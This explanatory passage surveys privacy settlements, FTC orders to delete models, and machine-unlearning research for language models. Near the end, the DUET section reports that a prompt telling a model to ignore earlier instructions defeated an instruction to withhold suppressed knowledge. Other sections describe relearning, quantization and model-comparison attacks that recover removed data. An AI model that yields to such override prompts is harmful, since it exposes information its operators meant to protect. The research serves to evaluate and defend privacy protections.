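People affected by a privacy violation may have no part in the settlement. Texas sued Meta over face recognition on Facebook and announced a $1.4 billion settlement in July 2024. It also sued Google over biometric data, location tracking and private browsing, and announced a $1.375 billion settlement in May 2025. In both cases the money goes to the state.

In Illinois, where individuals can sue over biometric privacy, Facebook's face recognition led to a $650 million class settlement. Only the attorney general can sue under Texas's biometric privacy law, so a Texan whose face Facebook had scanned had no claim of her own under that law to release or keep, and no settlement to opt out of. A state can get a large payment without finding each person, and the penalty may deter other companies. But the state can't consent on its residents' behalf, and penalizing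 a company for scanning their faces doesn't give it permission to scan them.

### Orders to delete models

A regulator can also require a company to delete the model itself. The study *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* defines this remedy, algorithmic disgorgement, as "destruction of models tainted by illegality". Without this remedy, a company could delete the photographs it had wrongly collected but keep a product built from them. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* describes a model's functions as a "legacy" of the information used to train it.

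The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) first used this remedy in 2019, when it ordered the political data firm Cambridge Analytica to delete any algorithms derived even partly from data the firm had illegally collected from Facebook users. In January 2021, the FTC applied the remedy to face recognition in a case against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. The FTC accused Everalbum of misleading users about face recognition and keeping photos after people had deactivated their accounts. Everalbum had also used photos from the app to develop its own face recognition technology.

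According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the settlement gave Everalbum 90 days to delete any models or algorithms it had developed "in whole or in part" with the wrongly obtained data. The company also had to get users' express consent before using their biometric data to develop face recognition in future. The FTC could have let it keep the old models if users agreed afterwards, but it required deletion.

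By the time the FTC reached two settlements with Amazon in 2023, it had used this remedy in five cases, according to CyberScoop. One of those settlements required Ring, Amazon's camera company, to delete algorithms derived from videos it had unlawfully reviewed. Law360 describes deletion of data and algorithms as a common remedy under Lina Khan, who chaired the commission until January 2025. It includes General Motors, which settled that month, among the companies affected.

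A 2026 case suggests that the FTC may now be less willing to order deletion. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave nearly three million users' photos, along with location and demographic data, to Clarifai, a face recognition company in which OkCupid's founders had invested. The FTC charged OkCupid and its sister company Match Group Americas over this sharing, which it said broke promises made to users, according to the *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief*. The settlement, announced in March 2026, bars the companies from misrepresenting their data practices but requires neither payment nor deletion.

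On the day of the announcement, FTC commissioner Mark Meador said that all options remained open but that a remedy "needs to actually solve the problem". A ban on future misrepresentation does little about photos that OkCupid had already handed over. Clarifai, which the FTC did not accuse of wrongdoing, certified in April, 12 years after the transfer, that it had deleted them. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reports that the company also told a member of Congress it had deleted the models trained on the photos. Clarifai didn't say how long it had used those models, and nobody outside the company knows whether other models derived from them still exist.

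Deletion was feasible here because Clarifai could identify which models it had trained on the photos. Deleting a general-purpose language model over one forum post would be much harder to justify, since millions of people may depend on the model and the post is a tiny part of its training data. The case for deletion is stronger if the developer obtained much of the data unlawfully, or if the model mainly does what people had objected to, such as recognizing their faces.

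### What could a person refuse?

These outcomes differ in whether anyone had a choice, and in what a refusal could change:

| Outcome | Could an affected person refuse? | What did refusal achieve? |
|---|---|---|
| Clearview settlement, before the court vacated its approval | Yes, by opting out | She could sue alone, but her face stayed in the database unless she could use a separate opt-out |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Yes, usually only by February 9, 2026 | She could sue alone; the pirated files had to go either way |
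| Texas's settlements with Meta and Google | No | She had nothing to opt out of |
| Everalbum order | No, the FTC decided | The company had to delete the models whatever she wanted |
| OkCupid settlement | No | The order required no deletion; Clarifai reported deleting the photos and models itself |

In the two settlements that people could leave, opting out preserved their legal claims but had no effect on any model. When companies deleted models, whether they had to or chose to, nobody asked the people in the photos. Everalbum's deletion gave a user who had refused face recognition the result she wanted, but it also applied to any users who would have let the company keep the model.

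## How can a trained model be made to forget one person's data?

The FTC made Everalbum delete whole models. A developer whose chatbot serves millions of people would rather remove only what Nora's post contributed, which is the aim of machine unlearning. *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (Cao and Yang, 2015) calls unlearning complete if the resulting system gives the same prediction as one retrained without the data, for every possible input.

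### What counts as forgetting

Cao and Yang's method suits systems that learn by keeping totals. Suppose a spam filter has trained on 1,000 spam messages, 300 of which contain the word "prize". It stores the two totals and uses their ratio, 30%, to judge new messages. To forget one of the 300, the program subtracts one from each total and gets 299/999, or 29.9%. Retraining on the other 999 messages would give exactly the same figure. A malware detector that Cao and Yang tested took more than a day to retrain but less than a second to unlearn a sample in this way.

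A language model has no such totals. The training program calculates each adjustment from the current weights, which already reflect every earlier batch of text. If Nora's post changed the weights slightly at step 1,000, every later adjustment also came out slightly different. Some researchers store the adjustment made for each batch so that they can subtract it later. Oualha lists this technique under exact unlearning, while *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (Domingo-Ferrer, Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) lists it as approximate. "Approximate" fits better, because subtracting one adjustment does not remove its effects on all the later ones.

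Training is also partly random. The program starts from random weights and shuffles the data, so two runs on the same text produce different models. Without Nora's post, her developer could therefore have ended up with any of a range of models, some more likely than others. Cao and Yang accepted a match with any one of them. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) set a stricter standard, which is now the usual meaning of exact unlearning. It requires the result to have the same probability distribution as a model trained without the data. If one in 1,000 models trained without Nora's post would complete her email address by luck, unlearning must also produce such a model one time in 1,000.

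Bourtoule and colleagues point out that training on the same data can produce different weights, and training on different data can produce the same weights. Nobody can therefore confirm exact unlearning by inspecting the finished weights alone. The assurance has to come from the procedure that produced them.

### Training again from scratch

Full retraining without the post meets the standard by definition. For Olmo 3, the open model described earlier, that would cost about $2.75 million. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model, cost $490 million and took 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, more than 200 times what the main phase of Olmo 3 used. Epoch AI lists that run as the largest known. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimated that GPT-4's training run cost $40 million and found that the cost of training the largest models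 had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016.

A developer that retrained a model like Grok 4 every three months to honor new refusals would spend almost $2 billion a year, but it would not have to repeat the research behind the model. Epoch AI estimates that about a tenth of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024 went to the final training runs of released models. Most of the rest paid for experiments and other preparation.

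Even if the developer leaves Nora's post out of its next model's training data, the post could influence that model through training text that the old model generated. Cao and Yang use "lineage" for everything a system derives from a piece of data, and argue that forgetting has to cover all of it.

### Splitting the data before training

Bourtoule and colleagues designed a way to make retraining cheaper, called SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. A developer has to adopt it before training. With a million records, it could work like this:

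1. The developer divides the records at random into 20 shards of 50,000.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard. The 20 models exchange no information.
3. It divides each shard into slices, for example ten of 5,000 records. It trains on the first slice, saves the weights, adds the second slice, saves again, and continues until it has used the whole shard.
4. When a user asks for a prediction, all 20 models give one, and the system returns the most common answer.

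Suppose Nora's record is in the eighth slice of shard 3. The developer deletes it, returns to the weights saved just before that slice and retrains the third model from there. The other 19 models were never trained on her record. Even without slices, the developer would retrain on only about 50,000 records instead of a million. With ten slices, the average deletion takes about 30% less work than retraining on the whole shard, but the developer has to store more copies of the weights.

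The savings shrink as more people ask. A randomly placed deletion misses any given shard with probability 19/20, so K deletions all miss it with probability (19/20)^K. With S shards, the expected number of shards that need retraining is therefore:

S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^K)

| Deletions | Shards affected, on average | Records to retrain on, all requests together | Records to retrain on, one request at a time |
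|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 226,000 | 250,000 |
| 20 | 12.8 | 641,000 | 1 million |
| 60 | 19.1 | 954,000 | 3 million |
| 100 | 19.9 | 994,000 | 5 million |

Handling 20 requests together saves about a third of the work compared with handling them as they arrive, but the first person has to wait until the twentieth request comes in. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding stops saving time once a batch contains about three times as many requests as there are shards. In this example that is 60 deletions, which on average leave only one shard untouched.

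The formula counts records, and one person may have many. If Nora wrote 20 posts and the developer scattered them at random, her refusal alone would affect about 13 shards. Bourtoule and colleagues avoid this by assuming that all of a person's data are in one shard, but a developer working from a web archive often can't tell which posts have the same author. They also suggest grouping the data of people likely to ask for deletion in small shards, but warn that this could make the system less fair, since people whom a model treats badly may be especially likely to withdraw their data.

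Splitting the data also weakens each model, because it learns from only a twentieth of the examples. In tests with 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled eight deletions from a set of shopping records 4.6 times as fast as full retraining, and 18 deletions from a set of house-number photos 2.5 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photos in 1,000 categories, SISA handled 39 deletions only 1.4 times as fast as full retraining, and the right label was among its five best guesses about 19 percentage points less often.

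Bourtoule and colleagues almost closed this gap by starting with a model already trained on public images and using SISA only for the later training. That works for a company adding its customers' data to an existing model, but it doesn't help Nora, whose post is in the public data used for the initial training.

Using more data doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose people withdraw one record in every million before each round of retraining, a rate that Bourtoule and colleagues consider realistic. To save any time, the developer needs more than one shard for every three withdrawals, so no shard can hold more than three million records, however large the whole collection is. A language model trained on three million web pages would be far weaker than today's chatbots, and the developer would have to run thousands of such models to answer one question. Recent work still applies SISA to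 small systems. For example, *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) uses it to remove a whole category of images from an image classifier.

### A guarantee of near-equality

Certified unlearning relaxes the exact standard but still gives a proof. Under the condition in Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, the unlearned model only has to be hard to distinguish from one that never had the data. Let T be any set of possible models, for instance all those that would complete Nora's email address. Then:

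e^(−ε) ≤ P(unlearned model is in T) / P(retrained model is in T) ≤ e^ε

The number ε (epsilon) sets how far the two probabilities may differ. If ε is 0, they are equal and the unlearning is exact. Suppose a retrained model would complete Nora's address 1% of the time. With ε = 0.1, the unlearned model must complete it between 0.90% and 1.11% of the time. With ε = 1, the range is 0.37% to 2.72%. With ε = 5, the upper limit is 148%, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 100%. A developer that advertises "certified" unlearning without giving its ε has therefore promised very little. Many methods also allow a small probability, δ (delta), that the bound fails.

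Unlearning can reveal that a record was used in training even when the new weights are close to those of a model retrained without it. Guo and colleagues describe a model in which one weight stays at zero unless a certain record was in the training data. If unlearning reduces that weight to 0.001 instead of zero, the model nearly matches the retrained one, but anyone who looks at the weight can tell that the record was there.

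In one method, the developer adds random noise during training to the quantity that training minimizes. When someone asks for deletion, the developer makes a single correction to the model's weights, and the noise hides any error the correction leaves. The possible error grows with each deletion, so the developer eventually has to retrain the model.

The calculation works because Guo and colleagues use linear models, which add up weighted features of the input. Plotting such a model's error against its weights gives a bowl with a single lowest point, where training ends. Deleting a record shifts the bowl slightly, and its slope and curvature at the old lowest point give the approximate location of the new one. For the simplest kind of regression, the correction is exact.

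The error of a deep neural network, the type of model behind language models, has many low points, not just one. Retraining with one record removed could lead to a different low point, and the slope at the old position can't show which. This is why most proofs cover only simple models. Even for those, one correction may not be enough. For models with very many features, *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) disputes Guo and colleagues' conclusion that it is.

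*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to any neural network. The developer first scales the weights down if their overall size exceeds a fixed limit, then continues training on everyone else's data, capping the size of each adjustment and adding random noise. If one copy of the model was trained with Nora's post and another without it, each noisy step makes the two copies harder to tell apart, until the difference falls within the chosen ε. The proof does not rely on any assumption about valleys, and the method works on a model that was trained in the ordinary way.

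However, the noise can ruin the model. In *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) applied the method to a small image classifier with ten categories. Its accuracy fell from 88% to below 20% (guessing would give 10%), and 300 further training steps didn't restore it. The total noise grows with the square root of the number of weights, so a model with 100 times as many weights gets ten times as much noise, while the cap on the useful adjustment stays the same.

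Dolgova and Stich also explain why such a guarantee is hard to combine with speed. The guarantee holds for any starting weights, including random ones. If the process could turn a trained model into a good unlearned model in 1,000 steps, it could also turn random weights into a nearly as good model in the same number of steps. Retraining from scratch would then take only 1,000 steps, so unlearning would save no time.

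Dolgova and Stich assume that the trained and retrained models start out close together, and they add noise to one block of weights at a time. On two sets of small images, this avoids much of the loss of accuracy. But the guarantee then depends on an estimate of the distance between the models, which the developer can't measure exactly without the retraining it wants to avoid. Dolgova and Stich themselves describe certified unlearning as of limited practical use for very large models.

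Another approach is to adjust the amount of noise for each person. A record that hardly affected the model needs less noise to hide its removal than an unusual one. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) develops such a method, but its only complete proof for training that itself includes noise covers ridge regression, a simple linear model. Its conclusion lists deep models as the main unsolved case. No certified method in this line of research is ready for a model the size of a commercial chatbot.

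### Limiting everyone's influence in advance

Differential privacy applies a similar bound before anyone refuses. A training method is differentially private if adding or removing any one record changes the probability of every possible outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. To achieve this, the training program limits how much each record can adjust the weights at each step and adds noise.

Adding noise makes results less accurate. Suppose a hospital publishes the number of its patients on dialysis. One patient changes the count by at most 1, so the hospital adds noise with a typical size of 1/ε. The published figure is off by about 1 when ε = 1, and by about 100 when ε = 0.01. An error of 100 matters little if the true figure is 10,000, but it makes a count of 40 patients with a rare disease useless. The same is likely to happen in training, where noise that hides one person's contribution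 can also hide what a few people have in common. Guo and colleagues write that most differentially private models lose significant accuracy even when ε is large.

They also observe that differential privacy already satisfies their condition for certified removal. If Nora refuses, the developer of a differentially private model can leave it unchanged, because her post could hardly have affected it. Bourtoule and colleagues don't accept this as unlearning, because the bound on her influence, ε, is small but never zero. If ε were zero, no record could affect the model, so it would learn nothing.

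This objection makes little practical difference for a single post and a small ε, but it matters much more as the number of refused records grows. Each record can contribute a factor of e^ε, so 50 posts by Nora with ε = 0.1 give a factor of e^5, or about 148. If 1,000 people refuse, the guarantee for their combined data is too weak to be useful, even though each person has strong protection. A developer could reasonably rely on differential privacy to protect people who never find out about the training, but would still need another way to handle a large group of refusals.

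Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues combine protecting data before training with removing it later. The developer first trains a model on a protected version of the data, using differential privacy, for example. It keeps a copy of this model, then fine-tunes the model on the original data to improve accuracy. When someone refuses, the developer returns to the saved copy and repeats the fine-tuning without that person's record. Only what the protected version revealed about the person can remain. The researchers tested this on four datasets of tables and images. The method would be harder to use with web text, because a forum post has no columns marked "name" or "diagnosis" to protect, and the fine-tuning would have to restore most of a chatbot's knowledge.

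### Approximate methods for language models

For large language models, researchers mostly use approximate methods without a proven bound. The developer trains the finished model a little further, which takes far less computation than a full training run. This requires the text that the model is meant to forget, so the developer has to find Nora's post and process it again. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) divides the methods into four groups.

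The oldest approach, gradient ascent, reverses training. Ordinary training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, a number that is high when the model gives the actual text a low probability. Gradient ascent adjusts them to raise the loss on Nora's post, so that the model becomes less likely to produce it. But the loss has no maximum. For a single token it is the negative logarithm of the probability, which is 0.7 at a probability of one half and 9.2 at one in 10,000, and rises without limit as the probability approaches zero. Continuing to raise it damages weights that the model needs for other text. Many versions therefore alternate between raising the loss on the chosen text and lowering it on text the developer wants to keep.

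Preference methods adapt a technique for teaching chatbots which of two answers people prefer. They treat the text to be forgotten as the worse answer and train the model to make it less likely than it was under the original model. Some versions also supply a better answer, such as "I don't know". The updates to the weights shrink as the text becomes less likely, whereas gradient ascent keeps pushing its likelihood down without limit.

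Other methods change the model's activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next as the model processes text. One method, RMU, adjusts the weights so that the activations for the chosen text move in a neutral direction. Later layers then receive little useful information when a user asks about Nora, while the activations for other text should stay roughly the same.

The fourth group of methods changes the model's output. In one version, the developer takes the model's own probabilities for the next token, lowers the probability of the token the model should forget, and trains the model to match the altered list. Oualha describes a cruder method that trains the model on copies of the sensitive information with random wrong details. For Nora's post, the developer might replace her illness with a different one, which would teach the model something false about a real person.

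Tiwary and colleagues compared eleven methods on questions about invented authors, using models with at most 8 billion weights. None met all four of their criteria, and only one adequately preserved the model's knowledge of the authors it was not meant to forget. They also proposed a procedure that can be added to any of the eleven. If a method has not changed the model enough, further training first makes the chosen text, on average, about 400 times less likely per token than under the original model. When a user asks a question, the original model drafts an answer. If the draft is much less likely under the unlearned model than under the original, the system rejects it and tries again without the rejected words.

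This improved the forgetting scores for every method. But the original model, whose weights still contain Nora's post, continues to write the answers. The unlearned model only catches the ones that reveal too much. The procedure is therefore an output filter, more sophisticated than a list of banned phrases but no more useful once someone else has the original weights.

### Keeping data in removable parts

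A person's data is easy to remove from some models because they store each training example separately. A nearest-neighbor classifier, for instance, judges a new case by comparing it with stored examples. Guo and colleagues note that deleting a stored example removes it from the model exactly and at once. Researchers have tried to make similar removal possible in neural networks by confining some of what they learn to parts that a developer can take out.

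Hendrix, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *TrustErase*, do this with an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model whose main weights stay fixed. They place a small grid of numbers, called a passport, in the middle of the adapter. With W for the main weights, A and B for the two halves of the adapter and C for the passport, the model computes with:

W + B × C × A

The researchers train A and B with many different passports. One passport stops the model from recognizing cats, and another stops it from recognizing trucks. The developer can switch between them immediately, without retraining or access to the original images, and a second small network can combine passports for several categories. Hendrix and colleagues tested the system on handwritten digits and small photographs. They also describe an earlier design in which a model learns a separate prompt for each category. Each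 prompt is a short list of numbers that the model processes along with the input, and deleting it makes the model forget that category.

Switching passports is fast because the developer has done the work beforehand. But A and B are shared and were trained on images from every category. Changing C alters how the model uses what it learned from the cat photos without removing it from A and B. SISA is slower but removes more, because only one of its models was trained on the record. A passport system would also need a passport for each person who might refuse, or a reliable way to build one later. Hendrix and colleagues worked with at most 100 categories.

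Separation works best when a part contains only the data that someone might withdraw. If a hospital lends its records to a developer, the developer can train an adapter on those records alone and delete it when the agreement ends. A developer can also keep forum posts in a database that a chatbot searches when it answers, instead of training the model on them. Deleting Nora's post from the database would then keep it out of all later answers. A developer can choose either design for data it has not yet used, but it can't move a post from an existing model's weights into a database.

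## Does unlearning honor a refusal?

Suppose Nora answers the developer's letter with a clear no. Whether unlearning would honor her refusal depends on what she objects to. It could be any of these:

- reproduction: the chatbot might tell a stranger her name, email address or illness;
- influence: her post helped shape the weights, even if nobody could ever notice;
- benefit: the developer earns money from a model it built partly from her words.

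| Measure | Reproduction | Influence | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Blocks it on the developer's own servers, if the filter catches every wording | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Approximate unlearning | May prevent it | Reduces it by an unknown amount | The developer keeps the model and its earnings |
| Exact unlearning | Prevents it, unless the same facts appear elsewhere | Removes it from this model | The developer stops benefiting from the post but keeps past earnings |
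| Deleting the model | Prevents it, except in copies | Ends with the model | The developer loses future earnings from the model |

No kind of unlearning takes back what the developer has already earned. It may even serve the developer's interests, because the developer can keep selling the model. If Nora objects to the developer benefiting from her data, deleting the model, as the FTC required of Everalbum, comes closer to what she wants.

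Exact unlearning would meet her objection to influence, but for a large language model the developer would generally have to pay for a new training run. Developers are more likely to offer an approximate method, so it matters how well those methods work.

### Tests with invented authors and real news

Forgetting is hard to test on a real person because researchers rarely know everything a model's training data contains about her. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by inventing 200 authors. They had GPT-4 write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each one, fine-tuned two language models on all 4,000 pairs, and then tried to make the models forget 2, 10 or 20 authors. For comparison, they fine-tuned other copies without the data on those authors.

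A model can refuse to answer and still contain the information, so the researchers also measured answer probabilities. For each question, they divided the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a reworded correct answer. A low ratio means the model still gives the correct answer a higher probability. They then tested statistically whether the unlearned model's ratios differed from those of the model that was never trained on data about the authors.

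None of the four unlearning methods passed when the models had to forget only two authors. With more authors to forget, some methods passed but left the models unusable. One model ended an answer about an author's future plans with "running running running". The damage was worst for the invented authors the models should have remembered, smaller for real authors and slight for general facts. Forgetting Nora might similarly make a model worse at answering questions about other kidney patients.

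Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, used real text: BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. They tested eight methods on models with 7 billion weights. Their scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how closely a model's wording matches the original text or the correct answer. These are some of the results for news:

| Model | Reproducing removed articles | Answering questions about removed articles | Answering questions about other articles |
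|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Trained without the removed articles | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent plus training on the other articles | 4.9 | 31.0 | 27.3 |
| Preference method plus training on the other articles | 1.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 |

The second row is the target. Gradient ascent, which reverses training on the chosen text, destroyed the model. The preference method stopped the model from reciting the articles but left most of its knowledge of them intact. That might satisfy a newspaper worried about copying, but Nora doesn't want the chatbot to reveal her illness at all, even in paraphrase.

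MUSE also tests whether someone can tell that a text was once in the training data. Most methods failed, some because the model still assigned the removed articles too high a probability, and others because it assigned them an abnormally low one. If a hospital's model gives one patient's record a lower probability than a record it was never trained on, an attacker can infer that the hospital removed it. On the news articles, only plain gradient ascent came close to passing, but it left the model useless.

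Refusals also come one after another. When the researchers removed four batches of articles from the models in turn, the models tended to get worse each time. They concluded in 2024 that the methods were not ready for real use.

### Compression can bring the text back

Companies often compress a model by rounding its weights, which makes it cheaper to run. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) that this can reverse unlearning. With unlearning methods designed to keep the rest of the model useful, models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. That rose to 83% after the researchers rounded each weight to four bits, which allows only about 16 different values.

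This happens because these methods change the weights very little, to avoid damaging the model. Suppose the largest weight in a block is 1, so that four-bit rounding works in steps of 0.125. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.300 to 0.290, both values round to 0.25 and the change disappears. Eight-bit rounding has steps of about 0.008, so the two values stay different.

In *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) confirmed the problem on the MUSE news articles, where the share of retained knowledge rose from about 13% to 54%. Their remedy imitates rounding during unlearning to force changes large enough to survive it. They also update only the layers that matter most for forgetting.

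In one of their tests, which combined gradient ascent with training on the other articles, a compressed model scored 50.1 on questions about the removed articles. With the remedy it scored 28.3, below the 33.1 of the MUSE model that was never trained on the removed articles, so the forgetting lasted through compression. But the model also lost a lot of knowledge it should have kept, scoring 32.8 on the other articles, compared with 55.0 for the MUSE model.

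Other recent methods also hold up fairly well:

- *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that four-bit rounding raised the score for knowledge of removed news by 9.4 points, to 28.8. For the Harry Potter books the score fell.
- *KUDA* (2026) found no consistent return of knowledge on MUSE, though rounding made the models somewhat less useful.
- *RepSelect* (2026) found almost no recovery after rounding, but tested hazardous biological knowledge, not personal data.

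Compressing a model can still weaken unlearning. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) finds that four-bit rounding generally weakens it more than eight-bit rounding does. But the problem now looks solvable, and a developer can at least check for it by testing the compressed version that customers will use.

### Further training can bring it back too

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) made a model forget ten of TOFU's invented authors, then briefly trained it on text about them that left out one book by each. One author had written *Promise by the Seine* and *Le Petit Sultan*. After unlearning, the model gave a wrong title for the second book, but it gave the right one after further training on text that mentioned only the first. When the original unlearning was light, the researchers recovered more than 70% of the missing titles and names in tests like this. More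 thorough unlearning made recovery harder.

They also studied the effect of repetition. They trained a model on lists of first names in which "Anthony" was often followed by "Mark", made it forget the lists, and then retrained it on passages ending at "Anthony". After 17 steps of retraining, the model again produced "Mark" in every test if the pair had appeared seven times in the lists. It did so in 23% of tests if the pair had appeared three times, and in none if it had appeared once. For Nora, the pair might be her name and "dialysis", and the link between them is much more likely to return if many pages repeat it than if it appeared only in her post.

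Hu and colleagues attributed the recovery to the connection between the new text and the forgotten text. *BLUR* (2025), a later benchmark, also found that closely related text restored more. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) questioned this in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* because BLUR's text sets differed in size, so the models trained for different numbers of steps. When they used the same number of steps for every set and recorded the highest recovery, most of the difference disappeared. In a Harry Potter test, meaningless filler text restored about as much as text about the characters.

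Yoon and colleagues think the sentence form of later training data matters more than its topic in restoring forgotten information. They made a model forget the names of several authors in the TOFU dataset and then trained it on one of two sets of questions. The first set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The second contained questions about the names of different authors, in the same form as the forgotten questions. In one comparison, training on the first set restored nothing, while training on the second restored forgotten names after a few updates.

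This result is more worrying for developers, because it's easy to avoid retraining a model on Nora's life but hard to avoid training it on ordinary questions and answers. As a remedy, the researchers reworded the text in many different ways before unlearning it, which greatly reduced the recovery and did less damage to the rest of the model.

A more thorough fix is to train a new model on the unlearned model's outputs. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) took a model trained on Korean and trained it further until its outputs matched those of a model never trained on Korean. The two behaved almost identically, but the first relearned Korean much faster, which shows that matching outputs isn't enough. When the researchers instead trained a randomly initialized model on the same outputs, it learned Korean about as slowly as the model that had never been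 trained on it.

They then developed a version that needs less computing. It partly scrambles the unlearned model's weights, then repairs them by training on the outputs the model gave before scrambling. At the strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one trained from scratch on filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computing. If the same ratio held for Olmo 3, the job would cost roughly $1.7 million to $2.2 million, compared with $2.75 million for a full rerun. This is the most convincing repair so far, but the researchers tested it by removing broad abilities, such as Korean or multiplication, from small models. Nobody has shown that it works equally well for one person's details in a large model.

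### What a filter has to remember

A developer could also leave the weights alone and tell the model to withhold certain answers. *DUET* (2026) tested such an instruction on 500 questions about Harry Potter. The instruction cut the model's score from about 40 to 4.5, but a prompt telling the model to ignore earlier instructions brought it back up to 37.6. The researchers also trained a model to behave as if it had the instruction, and the same prompt raised that model's score only from 6.0 to 7.3.

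A separate filter that checks each answer before the user sees it should resist this trick better, though it may miss a translation or an indirect description. To block answers that link Nora to dialysis, the developer may also need to keep a record of that link. Zhang and colleagues criticize filters for requiring developers to keep sensitive data. A filter can be a sensible way to protect Nora while the developer works on a better remedy, but it addresses only her objection to having her data reproduced.

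### Finding everything about one person

TOFU and MUSE give researchers the exact text to remove. Maini and colleagues point out that in real cases, finding that text is also a major problem. Nora's developer would have to find her post, any copies on other sites and every reply that quotes it, including those that use only her username. Benchmarks about real people don't cover cases like hers well. According to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), one uses 200 celebrities and another uses 100 people's Wikipedia pages.

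Suppose Nora's sister also wrote a public post about the dialysis. If the developer removes only Nora's post, the model can still learn about her illness from her sister's. TOFU aims more broadly to make the model forget everything about a person. That would protect Nora better, but it would override her sister, who may want her own story to stay. If everyone could demand this, politicians could remove criticism that other people wrote. A narrower rule could require removing only private facts, such as illnesses, and leave the rest of the sister's post alone.

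Even after perfect removal, a model may be able to infer the removed information from other data. In MUSE, a model trained without the removed articles still scored 33.1 on questions about them. Some of that score is probably due to chance overlap in wording, but some answers can be worked out from other text. If Nora's remaining posts describe a kidney diet and three hospital visits a week, a capable model may infer that she is on dialysis. Exact unlearning permits this because it only requires the model to be what training on the remaining data would have produced.

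The developer also can't apply unlearning to another company's model. If that company trained its model on chatbot answers that included Nora's details, the new model could have learned them too. If the chatbot never revealed them, the risk is much smaller. In the Korean experiment, the new models mostly failed to pick up an ability that the old one no longer showed. A developer that finds a leak therefore has good reason to block it quickly, before the leaked details end up in other training data.

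### Proof for the person who refused

If Nora asked the chatbot about herself and got no answer, she still wouldn't know whether the developer had removed her data or only hidden it. In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) used 150 unlearned models to compare 20 ways of measuring the difference.

Their own measure copies the unlearned model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, into the original model while both process the same text. If the original model can still produce the forgotten answer from those numbers, they still contain the information. The researchers repeat this for each layer and compare the results with those from a model that was never trained on the data. Scores range from 0, if the knowledge is intact, to 1, if it is gone.

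This measure distinguished a model that had learned about the invented authors from one that had not 97% of the time. Comparing the wording of the models' answers did so only 72% of the time. The measure was also among the more stable ones when the researchers compressed or retrained the models.

But it requires access to the weights and a comparison model trained without the data, and Nora has neither. The developer usually doesn't have the comparison model either, and if it did, it could deploy that model. The developer could instead insert invented biographies into the training data, as Wei and colleagues did, train a smaller comparison model without them, and let an outside auditor test the unlearning procedure on both. Nora would then have evidence that the procedure generally works, though not that the developer had found all of her posts.

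### How a deletion can expose someone

Removing data can also reveal it. Suppose a clinic publishes the total number of hours its patients spend on dialysis each week. The total is 412 while Alice is in the dataset and 400 after she leaves. Because the clinic recalculated the total exactly, anyone who sees both figures and knows that only Alice left can tell that she spends 12 hours a week on dialysis.

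Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, showed that something similar can happen with language models. They fine-tuned a model on a set of texts, then repeated the fine-tuning without a tenth of them. An attacker with both versions and the first half of a removed text tries to recover the second half. At each word, the attacker favors candidates that the old model found more likely than the new one did:

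score = (old probability)² / new probability

Suppose the old model gives "heart" a probability of 0.35 and "kidney" 0.30, while the new model gives them 0.40 and 0.10. The old model alone would choose "heart". The scores are about 0.31 for "heart" and 0.90 for "kidney", so the comparison favors "kidney", the word in the removed text. This formula is for the smaller of the two models tested, and a weaker version worked better for the larger one.

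On the MUSE texts, the smaller model's old version reproduced 10.1% of the second halves exactly. Using the old and new versions together raised the figure to 22.4%, and for Llama 2, a larger model, from 38.4% to 43.8%. The new versions alone reproduced about 1% or less. Retraining therefore protects people well if the old model disappears, but anyone who has saved a copy of it can learn more after the deletion than before. This is a realistic danger for developers that publish their weights. Others can reduce it by not giving users exact probabilities and by combining many deletions with other changes.

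### Can one person's deletion expose others?

In *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026) showed that deleting one person's data can also expose people who never asked for deletion. Suppose an organization publishes the median age, 52, of five people aged 31, 40, 52, 60 and 71. Alice, the oldest, then asks the organization to delete her data. If it reports the lower of the two middle ages among the remaining four people, the new median is 40, which reveals a second person's age.

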